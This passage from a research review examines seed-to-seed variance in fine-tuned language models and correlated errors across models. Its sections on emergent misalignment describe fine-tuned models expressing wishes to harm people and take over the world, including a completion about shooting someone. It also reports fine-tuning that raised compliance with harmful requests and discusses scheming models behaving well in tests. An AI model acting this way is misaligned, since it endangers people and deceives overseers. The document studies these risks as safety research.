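| Small | 4 (wider) | 23.2% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.80 |
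| Medium | 8 | 21.1% | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.054 | 0.76 |
| Base | 12 | 18.7% | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.72 |
| Large | 24 | 16.1% | 0.007 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.68 |

As the models grew, pretraining variance fell and fine-tuning variance rose, so the total hardly changed. The chance that one of two runs gets an item right and the other gets it wrong is twice the variance. For two fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model, that chance rose from 7.2% at the smallest size to 8.6% at the largest.

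Larger models made fewer mistakes, but their fine-tuned copies disagreed more often. The copies' error consistency, which measures agreement relative to chance, therefore fell from 0.81 to 0.68. Error consistency also fell between runs with different pretraining seeds, from about 0.72 to 0.63, although the share of items on which they differed dropped slightly, from 10.7% at the smallest size to 10.1% at the largest.

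Fine-tuning variance also generally rose with size on the other two tasks. Pretraining variance fell less regularly, and only the drop from Base to Large held across tasks. On at least 4% of MNLI items, the smallest models were right more often than the largest, even after Zhong and colleagues allowed for seed noise. Not all of these items had wrong labels.

These main results show that using a larger pretrained model doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of the fine-tuning seed. But they concern new examples from MNLI itself, so they don't show how the copies would differ on unfamiliar inputs.

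### A tenfold difference between two sizes of BERT

Jordan found a much larger effect on MRPC, a dataset of about 3,700 training pairs in which a model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases. He fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. After he removed the noise caused by the finite test set, the standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08 points. Real differences between runs therefore accounted for about 7% of the observed variance for BERT-base and 86% for BERT-large.

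Choosing BERT-base seeds by validation score barely improved test scores. The 15% of runs that did best on the validation set beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points. For BERT-large, however, a good validation score predicted a good test score.

Jordan treats BERT-large as a case of pathological instability. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) had earlier argued, in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, that such instability came from an optimization fault in the usual way of fine-tuning the model. Some runs failed completely, doing no better than a model that always gives the most common answer. In these runs, the training signal almost vanished in the lower layers, and the training loss hardly moved.

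Part of the fault lay in Adam, the optimizer that BERT uses. Adam scales its steps by running averages that start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Its standard version corrects for this by multiplying the learning rate at step t by

√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ).

This factor is about 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. The original recipe for BERT left it out, so the early steps were too large. Fine-tuning on RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, took only about 470 steps, so the factor would have mattered throughout.

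Mosbach and colleagues also tested the common view that small datasets cause the instability. They fine-tuned on 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full dataset, and the variance returned nearly to its original level. To reduce the instability, they restored the correction, kept the learning rate small, and made 20 passes through the data instead of three. They compared the two recipes on BERT-large over 25 seeds.

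| Dataset | Score (out of 100) | Mean, original recipe | Mean, with remedy | SD, original recipe | SD, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | Accuracy | 50.9 | 67.3 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | F1 | 84.0 | 90.3 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | Matthews correlation | 45.6 | 62.1 | 25.6 | 1.8 |

With the remedy, BERT-large had a standard deviation of 0.8 on MRPC, about the same as Jordan's figure for BERT-base before he removed test-set noise. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different scores and test items, but it suggests that much of the tenfold gap Jordan found came from training failures that affect the larger model more. Mosbach and colleagues saw no such instability in BERT-base.

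### What remains after the remedies

Mosbach and colleagues attribute the remaining spread to generalization, because runs with almost the same training loss still had noticeably different accuracy on new examples. Some of this spread may be noise, since they measured accuracy on the RTE development set, which has only 278 items. If the runs are calibrated, Jordan's formula for two-class problems predicts a standard deviation of about 2.4 points from the choice of items alone. The observed standard deviation was 2.7 points.

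But failed training can't explain the variation in the other BERT experiments. The 100 copies of BERT-base that diverged on HANS had all learned MNLI well. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the standard deviation of overall accuracy was no more than 0.3 points at any size, so the rise in fine-tuning variance wasn't due to a few runs that had learned nothing. The remedies make runs more likely to learn the task, but the runs may still learn different ways of doing it.

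### Separate basins in the loss landscape

McCoy and colleagues had guessed that their BERT copies ended up in different low regions of the loss landscape. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this on the same 100 copies by blending the weights of two copies, A and B:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

where α runs from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way along this line, the two copies lie in the same basin. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them, with height

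maximum over α of { L(θ(α)) − [ αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B) ] }.

For example, if both copies have a loss of 0.4 and the half-and-half blend has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is at least 0.3. Juneja and colleagues used ordinary MNLI examples to measure the highest barrier on any stretch of the line, then grouped the copies by the result.

The copies fell into two groups, of 88 and 12. The groups averaged 84.4% and 83.9% on MNLI, but 30.1% and 9.6% on the HANS items that had divided the copies. So the loss on familiar examples contained information about a copy's behavior on unfamiliar ones that was barely visible in its accuracy.

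Neither group had learned the intended rule. The smaller group mostly treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The larger group was more sensitive to grammar, but this led it to a different shortcut, treating any clause inside a sentence as implied by that sentence. A copy with this habit would classify "The doctor slept" as following from "If the doctor slept, the lawyer left."

More training didn't bring the groups together. Juneja and colleagues followed another set of 100 copies as they were fine-tuned to recognize duplicate questions, and these also formed two groups. Copies near the boundary sometimes drifted toward the larger group, while those near the center of either group became more firmly established in it. But on CoLA, only one of 48 copies was clearly separate, and it did better than the rest on unfamiliar kinds of sentence.

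The basins are separate only along straight lines. Juneja and colleagues also connected two copies from different groups by a curved path along which the loss stayed nearly constant, as is usual for neural networks. Fine-tuning evidently doesn't follow such paths from one group to the other, at least for the copies near the centers.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for where in the network the groups diverge. They took the ten copies that did best on the HANS items and the ten that did worst, and built hybrids by joining the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. Hybrids that switched copies early worked almost as well as the originals. When the switch came in about the last quarter of the network, hybrids of a good and a bad copy lost much of their accuracy on MNLI,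 but hybrids of two good or two bad copies didn't. So the copies had kept compatible early layers from their shared pretraining and diverged mainly near the end of the network.

### From basins to path dependence in larger models

These results led to a prediction about large language models in the post *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, which starts from a result in an appendix by Juneja and colleagues. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but a longer pretraining, and its fine-tuned copies did better on HANS and formed no clear groups. The post proposes that long pretraining makes one set of features clearly the most useful for a task, so every fine-tuning run relies on it, whereas shorter pretraining leaves several sets that seem about equally useful, so the seed determines which one a run uses.

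The largest language models of the time had seen most of their data only once and were still far from convergence, the point where further training stops helping. The post concludes that different fine-tuning runs of such models would probably generalize differently. By the same reasoning, a smaller model trained for longer, such as LLaMA, should give more consistent results than GPT-3. On this account, consistency depends on how close pretraining comes to convergence, so a larger model could vary more or less depending on how long its developers trained it.

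The evidence for this is thin, and the post is explicitly speculative. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its training objective and settings. Its copies formed no groups, but Juneja and colleagues found barriers between them about as high as those between BERT copies, so the RoBERTa copies did not all share one basin.

RoBERTa's copies are not always consistent either. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of RoBERTa-large, and on one version of RTE the copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 18 points. On average, two copies gave the same answer to only 72% of the questions. A spread that large suggests that some runs failed, so it may reflect the fault that Mosbach and colleagues described.

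Fine-tuning the same pretrained model differently can reduce the barriers. When Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's new output layer before the rest of the network, the barriers shrank greatly and the strong grouping disappeared. But the distribution of scores on HANS shifted only slightly, so removing the barriers may do little to make the copies behave as intended.

### Repeated fine-tunes of models with billions of parameters

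*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that large models are rarely compared across seeds because of the cost. Few of the existing comparisons concern behavior rather than benchmark scores. The clearest recent case where agreement between runs differs for familiar and unfamiliar inputs comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a speech model built around a 2-billion-parameter language model, on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech collection.

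All six runs started from identical weights, including the weights that fine-tuning changed, so the seed could affect the results mainly through the order of the recordings and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Ginjala and colleagues measured the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words. The best and worst runs were 0.04 points apart on new LibriSpeech recordings and 8.57 points apart on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The run that did best on LibriSpeech did worst on Common Voice.

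The runs also differed in their accuracy for different groups of speakers. On a third collection of recordings, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds, while the usual margin of error for a single run, which reflects only the choice of recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

Ginjala and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model and three seeds. The highest and lowest scores differed by 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice. Three runs will usually have a smaller range than six, so comparing the ranges exaggerates the effect of size. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the ranges on Common Voice correspond to standard deviations of about 3.4 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. The larger model may really vary less, but three runs are too few to establish it.

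The training data had a clearer effect. Adding 500 hours of more varied recordings reduced the influence of the seed on most, but not all, measures of fairness. But adding more of the same kind of data, by going from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings, increased the spread between seeds, and so did making three passes through the data instead of one. The effect of variety resembles the grammar experiments by Qin and colleagues, where more varied sentences made runs settle on one rule.

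Large variation also occurs in a much bigger model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three runs of fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. The runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Changing the seed affected accuracy more than any tested change to the data or the recipe. The share of questions on which a model never gave its answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. How much the runs agreed depended on the behavior, though, since all three always reasoned in Greek and the length of their reasoning barely changed.

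Other measurements vary little from one fine-tuning run to the next. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measures how fine-tuning shifts a Llama model's internal representations of social groups. The average shift differed by 0.38 between two training datasets, while its standard deviation across three seeds was 0.013 on one and 0.024 on the other. But similar internal representations don't show that the runs would give similar answers.

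Compliance with harmful requests is a more direct test of safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of ordinary instructions, with five seeds each, then gave them 440 unsafe requests. Both models complied more often after fine-tuning on either dataset, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the widest case, Llama-3.2-1B complied with between 73% and 82% of requests. Some of that gap comes from sampling the answers at random. Because the two models come from different developers, a difference between them couldn't be attributed to size.

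### Emergent misalignment across seeds and sizes

The fine-tuning result closest to the concerns behind the counting argument is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world, although nothing in the fine-tuning data mentioned such things.

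Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion parameters, using two seeds for each open model. They fine-tuned one version on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. Each version then completed 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while an insecure-code version described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting.

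Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how far the insecure version scored below the secure one.

| Model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second seed only |
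| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second seed only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second seed only |
| Seven other models | 4 to 120 billion | – | – | Neither seed |

Larger models tended to become more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the average gap. Most of the smaller models showed no effect with either seed, some models showed an effect with one seed, and two of the largest showed it with both. This looks somewhat like the rise and fall of variance for skills that only some runs learn. If the pattern is real, the seeds agree in the smallest and largest models, but in the largest they agree on misaligned behavior.

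Two seeds can't establish such a pattern. A model that became misaligned in half of all runs would have a 25% chance of doing so in both. The labels may also exaggerate the difference between seeds. Llama's gap of 0.99 with the first seed did not count as significant, while Qwen3-235B's gap of 1.02 did. Size alone doesn't separate the cases either, because DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is as large as the most affected model and gave a mixed result. The difference between the two seeds also shows no steady trend with size. It was 1.36 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.19 for Qwen3-235B.

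The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every few steps during about 40 steps of training. For Qwen3-235B, the last version without significant misalignment was saved at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Developers who stopped training at a step that was safe in an earlier run could therefore get a misaligned model from a new seed.

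The results were more uniform when Schreiber and Goldstein instead fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned on the same sentences. Many of those sentences concern harm and safety, which are much closer to medical advice than to computer code, so the medical data did more to determine how the models would respond.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for runs that would learn a narrow task without becoming misaligned more broadly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training to try to reach different minima. No run with similar or lower training loss was substantially better aligned. Apparent differences between runs shrank as the number of test answers grew, so they were probably mostly noise.

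The BERT copies, by contrast, learned different strategies despite having nearly the same accuracy on familiar examples. Zhang and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule but not the seed, so their experiment doesn't directly measure run-to-run variance. Bad financial advice doesn't specify how to answer unrelated questions, so the data underdetermines the wider misalignment. But if new seeds give the same result, the training procedure would still produce that misalignment every time.

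## Large models that make the same mistakes

Retraining a large model with new seeds is expensive, but developers have already trained hundreds of large language models separately. Researchers who compare these models find that they share many wrong answers, and that more accurate models share more of them. This overlap suggests that large training runs converge, but it is only indirect evidence about run-to-run variance, because the models differ in much more than the seed and are often less independent than they seem.

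### Shared wrong answers across developers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They excluded all other questions so that high accuracy wouldn't inflate agreement. The answers came from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, and one hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

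When both models in a pair answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give one third. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of HELM pairs exceeded the chance rate.

Some pairs agreed far more than others. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both missed about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

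They then fitted a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models contributes to its agreement when the other features stay fixed. The table shows the agreement the regression predicts for two models from different companies, calculated from the published coefficients. High and low accuracy mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

| Accuracy of the two models | Same wrong option, HELM | Same wrong option, Hugging Face |
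|---|---|---|
| Both low | 52% | 39% |
| One high, one low | 58% | 38% |
| Both high | 74% | 45% |

Pairs of accurate models agreed most on both leaderboards, but accuracy had a much larger effect on HELM. Models from the same developer agreed about 2 percentage points more often on HELM and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, sharing a base architecture added another 8 points.

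In the Hugging Face regression, the only one that includes model size, the number of parameters had almost no effect on agreement once accuracy was held fixed. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of one model's size raised agreement by about 0.1 points. Kim and colleagues describe their finding as one about "larger and more accurate models", and size could still matter by making models more accurate. But better data and training methods also do that, and the regression doesn't separate the effects of these causes.

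### The trend with ability

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA, their measure of agreement beyond chance, to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Average similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. It rose in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

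CAPA can rise just because models become more confident, but confidence doesn't seem to explain the whole trend. Similarity still rose when Goel and colleagues gave each model's chosen answer a probability of 1, and error consistency rose too. A measure based on Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares probabilities without correcting for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

They also checked whether question difficulty explained the trend, by grouping the questions by how many models had answered them correctly. Average similarity was about the same at every level, with a slight increase on the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which developers have fine-tuned to follow users' requests, than among base models, which have only been pretrained. Goel and colleagues suggest that this may be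 because developers use similar instruction data.

The architecture comparison was between transformers and Falcon Mamba, a network of a different design. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and similar accuracy. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Pair | CAPA, base models | CAPA, instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and a Llama or Mistral transformer | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |
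| Falcon transformer and a Llama or Mistral transformer | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |

Base models from different developers agreed barely more than they would by chance, although they had presumably learned from much of the same web text. After instruction tuning, the Falcon transformer was more similar to its competitors than to its own developer's Mamba model. This suggests that much of the similarity between models of this size comes from post-training, the stages after pretraining. But the comparison involves only a few models, and instruction tuning may have raised CAPA partly by making the models more confident.

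### Hard questions and tempting options

Two models can share mistakes just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and each model is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 10% of the time on the hard ones. Suppose also that on any given question the models' mistakes are independent. They will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. Each model's overall accuracy is 50%, so the usual formula puts chance agreement at only 50%, and error consistency is (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64.

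Tempting wrong options have a similar effect. If every model that misses a four-option question has a 75% chance of choosing one particular wrong option and a 12.5% chance of choosing each of the other two, two such models will choose the same one 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59% of the time, almost exactly the HELM figure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for either effect.

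Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed both leaderboards with difficulty included. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model j is right on item i is

P(right) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how strongly ability matters for that item. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so the formula could also capture tempting wrong options.

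On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, difficulty did not seem to explain some of the agreement, which was associated with shared model families and contributors.

This method can overcorrect, because it estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the affected questions will be counted as hard. When Jo and colleagues fitted the formula only to OpenAI's models, those models' mistakes looked unrelated, but the correlation reappeared as they added other developers' models. They also prove that a flexible enough account of the questions can explain away any amount of agreement. They conclude that the HELM data aren't enough to tell whether the models are really alike.

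This correction is useful for estimating how similarly two models would behave on other inputs, because agreement caused by the wording of particular questions is weak evidence of that. It shouldn't be made when predicting whether a second training run would give the same answer, since runs that all choose the same tempting option really do agree.

Models agree much more on some questions than on others. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. Across the 160 questions, the actual share was spread roughly evenly between that level and 100%.

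There is also evidence that shared mistakes depend partly on which two models one compares, and not only on the questions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they estimated chance agreement from how often the other 36 models gave matching wrong answers to the same question, which allows for tempting options. They also estimated how similarly the two models write by measuring how well their answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts compressed together. Pairs with less similar writing shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even at the same accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22.

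### Newer models and other tasks

Shared errors also appear in newer models. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This may not be comparable with the 60% on HELM, because 87% may be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. In that case, only about 77% of pairs of failing models would have chosen the same wrong option.

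The results of voting don't depend on that definition. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, so if their mistakes had been independent, a majority of the 15 would have been right on about 98% of the questions. The majority was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Some of the shared mistakes came from the questions themselves. Among the ten hardest, two relied on a document that the models had not received, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Models also tended to miss questions where the right answer was "both" or "none of the above".

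Manrique and colleagues found that models grouped by ability more than by developer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the similarity measure was raw agreement, which includes shared correct answers. With accuracies of 86.9% and 90.5%, Opus and Gemini must both have been right on at least 77% of the questions, so this grouping is weak evidence of shared mistakes.

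Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge the quality of other systems' answers. Across ten judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. When n judges' errors all have correlation ρ, they carry as much information as

n / [ 1 + (n − 1)ρ ]

independent judges, which gives about 3.5 for ten judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different developers.

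Choosing models from different families may barely reduce how often they accept the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on true and false claims. They used a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's judgment from its internal activations. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for same-family pairs and 0.26 for different-family pairs, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher for different-family pairs.

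Their formula shows why. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a share

p₁p₂ + ρ √[ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ].

If two models each get 20% of inputs wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of inputs. A correlation of 0.36 between their mistakes raises this to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. Differences in the models' error rates can easily outweigh that gap of 1.6 percentage points.

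Forecasts of future events test models on questions whose answers can't be in the training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Excluding the questions whose answers might have leaked into training gives 0.78. But if error means the forecast minus the outcome, some of the correlation is automatic, because all the models' forecasts are scored against the same outcomes. For example, two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any insight or misconception.

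### From developers to seeds

Models from different developers also have different seeds. If they gave the same answer to every question, one might infer that changing the seed alone would make little difference. To make this precise, suppose the answers of two models differ partly because of their developers' recipes and partly because of chance in each training run. If these two sources are independent, then

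variance between developers = variance from recipes + run-to-run variance.

The variance between different developers' models is therefore an upper bound on run-to-run variance. But the measured agreement is too low for this bound to be very informative. On HELM, two models that both missed a question chose different wrong options 40% of the time.

The trend with ability also doesn't show whether run-to-run variance falls. Suppose the variance between developers' models falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Developers might have adopted similar data and methods, which reduced the variance from recipes from 0.08 to 0.03 while run-to-run variance stayed at 0.02.

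Even the ceiling doesn't hold if the models aren't independent. In distillation, developers train one model on another's outputs. Suppose one run of a leading model picks up an odd belief by chance, and other developers then train their models on its answers. Those models will share the belief, but a new run of the leading model might not. Models from different developers could then agree more than two runs of the same recipe would.

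Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to limit this problem, but one developer can still build on another's model. The Colombian study, for instance, includes both Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a Llama 3.3 Nemotron model, which Nvidia built from it. The nearly identical mistakes of text-unicorn and Palmyra may also reflect an undisclosed connection.

Shared web text and similar post-training would also make runs of one recipe with different seeds agree, since those runs have both in common. That would mean the training data largely determine the answers to these questions, but not that larger models vary less. More capable models also tend to be newer, and if newer models share more training data, agreement could rise with ability even if size had no effect.

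None of these studies varied the seed while holding the recipe fixed. The experiments that did provide weaker evidence for convergence. Disagreement on ordinary text fell only slowly with size, and the refusal patterns that Chang and colleagues compared showed no steady trend. Most of the developer comparisons also use exam questions, which are familiar inputs for language models, so they are weaker evidence about the unusual situations that the underdetermination premise concerns.

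### Bias and variance

A common way to separate shared mistakes from individual ones is to split error into bias and variance. For one input, let y be the correct value, f_s the prediction of the run with seed s, and f̄ the average prediction over all seeds. Then

average of (f_s − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (f_s − f̄)².

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which stays the same no matter how many runs are averaged. The second is the variance between runs. Suppose four runs give the correct answer probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, when the ideal is 1. The average squared error is 0.30. The average prediction is 0.5, so the squared bias is 0.25 and the variance is 0.05. Averaging the four predictions would remove only a sixth of the average squared error.

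Language models' loss splits into bias and variance in the same way if one averages the logarithms of the probabilities. The variance is the gain from averaging that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured, and the bias is the more than 85% of avoidable loss that would remain after averaging.

To see why shared mistakes indicate bias, take two runs, s and t, with independent seeds. The average product of their errors is

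average of (f_s − y)(f_t − y) = (f̄ − y)².

This holds because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The error that two runs share therefore equals, on average, the squared bias.

If two runs of the same training procedure often give the same wrong answer, the procedure consistently leads to that answer. Comparing models from different developers measures only the bias that their methods share. It misses any mistake that every run of one developer's procedure makes but other developers' models don't.

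Bias here means the distance between the average prediction and the correct one. It is different from inductive bias, though a procedure whose inductive bias favors the wrong function will also be biased in this sense.

*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) separated variance caused by the choice of training examples from variance caused by optimization, which includes the effect of the seed. In networks with more than enough parameters to fit their data, only the variance from optimization fell with width. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that as networks got wider, variance rose and then fell, while bias fell throughout. Deeper networks had lower bias but higher variance, on both familiar and out-of-distribution data.

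The 2020 study also found that most of the drop in accuracy on out-of-distribution data came from higher bias, while variance rose only slightly. So the networks shared most of the additional mistakes.

### Repeated answers from one model

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to ask how more capable AI systems will fail. A system might consistently pursue the wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or it might behave erratically, which would appear as variance. They define error-incoherence as

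variance / (squared bias + variance).

A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means that all its error comes from inconsistency.

To see the effect of size, they tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU. They collected at least 30 answers per question from each model, varying the random sampling and the worked examples in the prompt. They sorted the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, a rough measure of difficulty.

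Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or increased with size, though this trend was noisy. The same pattern appeared on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward a function's minimum. Larger transformers came closer to the minimum, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased.

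Higher error-incoherence doesn't always mean a model's answers vary more. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.05 for each. The variance has halved, but error-incoherence has doubled from 0.25 to 0.5 because the squared bias fell proportionally more.

Reasoning length had a clearer effect than model size. In Qwen3 and in models from Anthropic and OpenAI, error-incoherence rose as the reasoning got longer, even when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence.

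They think the results suggest that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But most of their tasks had a clear correct answer, and they believe the training objectives matched it well. They warn that if developers train for the wrong objective, the resulting bias could account for most of the error as models improve.

Hägele and colleagues measured this variance by asking the same trained model the same question repeatedly, so it is not run-to-run variance. They explain that bias and variance traditionally describe what happens when one retrains a model. With several training runs and many answers from each, researchers could split the total variance into a part between runs and a part within runs, much as Zhong and colleagues split it between pretraining and fine-tuning seeds.

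For a yes-or-no question, count yes as 1 and no as 0. The table shows three cases with the same total variance of 0.25.

| Run A answers yes | Run B answers yes | Variance between runs | Variance within a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% of the time | 20% of the time | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Always | Never | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first row, each run is as erratic as possible, but retraining changes nothing. In the last row, each run is perfectly consistent, and the seed determines the answer. *The Hot Mess of AI* measures only the variance within a run, so its results don't show whether run-to-run variance rises, falls or stays the same as models grow.

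## What agreement on tests can show about goals

Even if researchers retrained a large model several times and every run behaved alike on every test, the runs might not have the same goals. A handful of runs can easily miss a rare outcome, and tests can leave out the situations in which the runs would differ. Scheming models would also all have a reason to behave well in tests, even if their goals were quite different.

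### How many agreeing runs are enough

Let p be the chance that a new run behaves differently from what researchers expect. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them behave as expected is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If p were above the bound, all n runs would behave as expected less than 5% of the time. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

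| Runs that all behave as expected | Upper limit on p at 95% confidence | Best guess for p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 25% |
| 5 | 45% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 1% |

The best guess in the last column, 1/(n + 2), assumes that every value of p seemed equally likely before the first run. Researchers could start from a lower guess if they had good reasons, independent of the n runs, to expect convergence. Most experiments that repeatedly train models with billions of parameters have ten runs or fewer, so on their own they can't rule out that a quarter of runs would turn out differently.

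The calculation also assumes that researchers choose the behavior in advance. If they only notice afterward that five runs agree on something, the bound is too optimistic. When a run is equally likely to do either of two things, all five runs will do the same thing 2 × 0.5⁵ = 6.25% of the time.

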